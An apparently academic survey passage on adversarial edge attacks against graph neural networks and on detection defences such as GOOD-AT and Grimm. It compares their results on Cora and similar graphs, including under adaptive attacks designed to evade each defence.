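A defender who has a clean graph can attack it to produce training examples. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) call their version GOOD-AT in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*.

1. Train a GCN on the clean graph and fix its weights.
2. Attack the graph with PGD, using the tanh-margin loss.
3. Describe each edge by the GCN's outputs for its two nodes and their original features. Train a small neural network to separate the attack edges from the original ones.
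4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 20 times. PGD draws its final flips at random, so each detector sees different attack edges.
5. When a possibly altered graph arrives, delete every edge that at least one detector flags, then classify the nodes with the GCN.

When PGD changed 15% of Cora's edges, a plain GCN's accuracy was 66.4% and GOOD-AT's was 81.6%. A separate experiment in the same paper reports only 76.8% for GOOD-AT with 20 detectors and the same share of edges changed, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Without an attack, accuracy with 20 detectors was 85.3%, which suggests that false alarms reduced accuracy only slightly.

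GOOD-AT worked well against unfamiliar attacks, unlike Mu and colleagues' detectors of attacked graphs. It withstood graphs that attackers had altered to defeat several other defences, although it was trained only on PGD attacks. However, it needs a clean graph and can't restore deleted edges.

HideNSeek, the method in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, also trains an edge scorer to distinguish original edges from potential attack edges. It combines the edge scores into one measure of how noticeable the whole attack is. In tests with five attacks, the scorer distinguished attack edges better than eleven other methods.

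### Grimm: signals that appear during training

Grimm tracks how a model's hidden vectors change while the model trains on a poisoned graph. It records a trajectory for each node, which is the sequence of the node's vectors over the training rounds. It also records a trajectory for the information that passes along each edge.

1. Generate many artificial trajectories within the range that training could produce.
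2. Discard those that resemble trajectories from a part of the graph known to be clean. Use the rest as patterns of abnormal behaviour.
3. Flag a node if its trajectory is close to these patterns.
4. If one of the node's edges also looks abnormal, delete that edge. If all its edges look normal, assume that the attacker removed one, and try restoring edges until the trajectory looks normal.
5. Return the model's weights to an earlier round and continue training.

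Step 4 makes Grimm the only method here that tries to identify and restore individual deleted edges. Liu and colleagues tested it against Metattack, the label-free attack CLGA and the reinforcement-learning attack RL-S2V. The table shows accuracy after Metattack with a 20% budget.

| Graph | GCN | Jaccard pruning | GCN with Grimm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 59.0% | 73.2% | 73.5% |
| Citeseer | 62.7% | 66.9% | 70.8% |
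| PubMed | 70.0% | 76.6% | 75.1% |
| Pol.Blogs | 52.3% | 70.6% | 82.1% |

Grimm outperformed Jaccard pruning by a wide margin on Pol.Blogs but not on Cora or PubMed. It also had a randomly chosen tenth of each graph that the attacker could not alter. Taking the normal trajectories from another graph instead of this protected tenth lowered the GCN's accuracy to 71.0% on Cora and 76.5% on Pol.Blogs.

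Liu and colleagues argue that attacked nodes inevitably have distinguishable trajectories. As stated, their theorem shows only that some function separates attacked from unattacked nodes, not that a detector can find it without labelled examples. Their illustration compares attacked nodes that the model misclassifies with unattacked nodes that it classifies correctly, so the difference may partly reflect misclassification. Unattacked nodes that the model misclassifies might look abnormal too.

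### What each signal requires

| Signal | Class labels | Model | Trusted clean data | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge gradient | True or predicted | Victim, or one the defender trains | Not required | Only by scoring absent pairs |
| Jaccard similarity | None | None | None | No |
| GNNGuard | For training | Is itself the classifier | None | No |
| EDoG | Some, to predict classes | Trains its own | None | Not tested |
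| DeepInsight | None, but needs examples of attacked nodes | None | Clean nodes as examples | At the level of nodes |
| GOOD-AT | For training | Trains its own GCN | Whole clean graph | No |
| Grimm | For training | Hidden vectors during training | Part of a graph | Yes, by trying restorations |

Jaccard similarity has an advantage over gradients after poisoning, because retraining changes the model but not the words in two papers. A gradient is more useful for judging whether an odd-looking edge affects a prediction. Combining the two could remove some false alarms but would miss harmful edges between similar nodes.

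### Attacks designed against the defence

Most of the results above come from attackers who did not know about the detector. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, tested defences against attackers who knew about them. The researchers surveyed 49 published defences and, before running any experiments, selected seven that represent the main approaches.

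- Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard filter edges by similarity.
- SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a simpler approximation that keeps only its strongest patterns.
- ProGNN learns a cleaned graph and the classifier together.
- GRAND trains on randomly altered features and neighbourhoods.
- RGCN represents nodes by probability distributions and gives uncertain features less weight.
- Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with something closer to a median.

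Mujkanovic and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the data, the defence and its weights. They first look for an obvious weakness, such as a filter that the attacker can avoid by considering only edges that pass it. They then run gradient attacks on the defended model itself. Where a hard threshold or an unstable calculation blocks the gradient, they remove or replace that part during the search, but always test the final flips on the complete defence. They also tune the loss and the attack's settings. For poisoning, they combine PGD with meta-gradients.

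On average, these attacks lowered the measured robustness by 40% compared with attacks that ignored the defence. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the rest were about as robust as one. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% at a budget of only 2%. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in some settings. A first working attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to develop, and one on SVD-GCN took three days.

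Li and colleagues later used the same collection of attacks to test GOOD-AT and reran the older defences. The next table gives the scores on Cora. A score of 0 means the model does no better than one that ignores the edges, and 1 means perfect accuracy at every budget. "Standard" is the attack designed for a plain GCN, and "adapted" is the one designed for the defence in that row.

| Model | Evasion, standard | Evasion, adapted | Poisoning, standard | Poisoning, adapted |
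|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 0.34 | – | 0.15 | – |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| GNNGuard | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| ProGNN | – | – | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| GRAND | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| RGCN | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

In the evasion tests, the two similarity filters lost most of their advantage over the plain GCN. The poisoning attack designed for GNNGuard reduced Jaccard-GCN's score to 0.13, which is lower than its score under the attack designed for Jaccard-GCN itself. The two defences rely on the same signal, so an attack that avoids one filter can often avoid the other.

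Mujkanovic and colleagues found that deleting edges was particularly effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. A filter can't restore a deleted edge, so an attacker facing a filter has good reason to delete edges instead of adding them. This undermines detectors that assume most flips are additions.

The strongest adaptive attack on single nodes was usually a greedy search that tested every possible flip, rather than a gradient attack. An attacker who knows that the defender ranks edges by gradient could use this kind of search and skip any edge that would rank too high.

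These tests assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, which Mujkanovic and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. They also mostly use two citation graphs. But they cover only particular attacks, so a better attack could lower the scores further.

### Adaptive attacks since 2025

*EDoG* had already included a simple adaptive test, in which the attacker could add only the quarter of edges with the least suspicious scores. This restriction cut the attack's success rate by more than half in most cases. However, the attacker computed the scores only once, on the clean graph, and did not search for combinations of edges that would remain inconspicuous when added together.

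Several newer defences have been tested less rigorously. The three attacks used to test Grimm did not account for its trajectories. Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, deletes the 20% of edges with the highest values of a spectral score like the one in SEA. To test this defence, Wang chooses the attack's edges on the original Citeseer graph and adds the same edges to the pruned graph.

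The pruning helped very little, even against an attacker that had not adapted to it. It lowered accuracy on the clean graph from 68.4% to 66.2%. Under the strongest attack, accuracy was 66.3% with pruning and 66.2% without it. The attack lowered the pruned model's accuracy less mainly because the pruning had already lowered it.

Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, study changes to node features, not edges. For a GCN without the ReLU, they prove that the change with the largest total effect on the node scores has a simple form. If γ limits the sum of the squared changes, the change to node v's features is

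√(γ d_v / Σ_w d_w) × w₁.

The first factor depends only on the graph and the budget. The vector w₁ is the feature direction that the model's combined weight matrices amplify most, so it depends only on the model. The attack therefore changes high-degree nodes more, whereas edge attacks tend to use low-degree ones. The attack also needs no gradients.

Mafi and colleagues then train a GCN to keep its outputs stable when features change in this direction. This training raised accuracy under their attack from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora, but only from 40.6% to 42.6% on PubMed. They did not test attacks that adapt by using other spectral directions. They also leave an equivalent result for edges to future work, so the separation principle gives no evidence that a defender can detect altered edges.

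*EvA*'s evolutionary search could be the basis of a stronger adaptive attack on edges, because a hard filter that blocks gradients would not stop it. The attacker could run the search on the complete defended model, or reject any list of flips that sets off a detector.

### The trade-off between damage and conspicuousness

The one-layer GCN formula gives a reason to expect a trade-off between damage and detectability. A neighbour that carries strong evidence for a wrong class usually has features unlike the target's, so a harmful edge also tends to be conspicuous. An attacker who avoids such edges must do less damage or make more flips.

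Li and colleagues measured this with two attacks on GOOD-AT that had access to its detectors. One runs PGD as usual but, when it samples the final graph, rejects any flip that a detector would flag. The other adds the detectors' scores to the loss as a penalty. The table shows accuracy on Cora.

| Budget | GCN, ordinary PGD | GOOD-AT, ordinary PGD | GOOD-AT, flagged flips rejected | GOOD-AT, penalty |
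|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78.3% | 84.3% | 82.6% | 82.9% |
| 6% | 75.1% | 83.6% | 81.1% | 81.7% |
| 15% | 66.4% | 81.6% | 76.5% | 78.6% |

When the attack rejects flagged flips, all its added edges pass the detectors, so GOOD-AT behaves much like a plain GCN. The attack needed a 15% budget to lower accuracy to 76.5%. Ordinary PGD on the undefended GCN would reach that level with a budget of about 4.6%, judging by its results at 3% and 6%. On this graph, the attacker therefore needed roughly three times as many flips to avoid the detectors.

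This measures the trade-off, but it probably overestimates how much damage an attacker gives up to avoid detection. The rejecting attack applies the detectors only at its last step, so most of its search goes to edges it can't use. A search restricted to undetected edges from the start might do more damage.

Poisoning attacks also do less damage when they avoid a pattern that defenders can exploit. Metattack concentrates its flips on training nodes, so Li and colleagues forced it to spread them evenly over Cora. With a 20% budget, the GCN's accuracy was 66.8% after this version and 60.3% after the ordinary one. Concentrating DICE's flips on training nodes made that attack stronger, lowering accuracy from 77.1% to 73.8%.

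Li and colleagues hypothesize, without proof, that a more damaging attack is always easier for an ideal detector to catch. The hypothesis is close to circular, because they describe an ideal detector as one for which neither the attacker nor the defender can improve its results by changing strategy.

How much of its effect an attack loses by hiding depends heavily on the detector. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* finds that attackers can get around measures based on simple rules and still do about as much harm. When Liu, Wang and colleagues limited how far their attack could lower homophily, it kept about two thirds of its effect.

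The damage from an attack has to be measured on the defended model, because that is the model the attacker needs to fool. Avoiding SVD-GCN's filter made the evasion attack less harmful to a plain GCN, which scored 0.58 after it, compared with 0.34 after the standard attack. But the same evasion attack left SVD-GCN itself with a score of 0.02.
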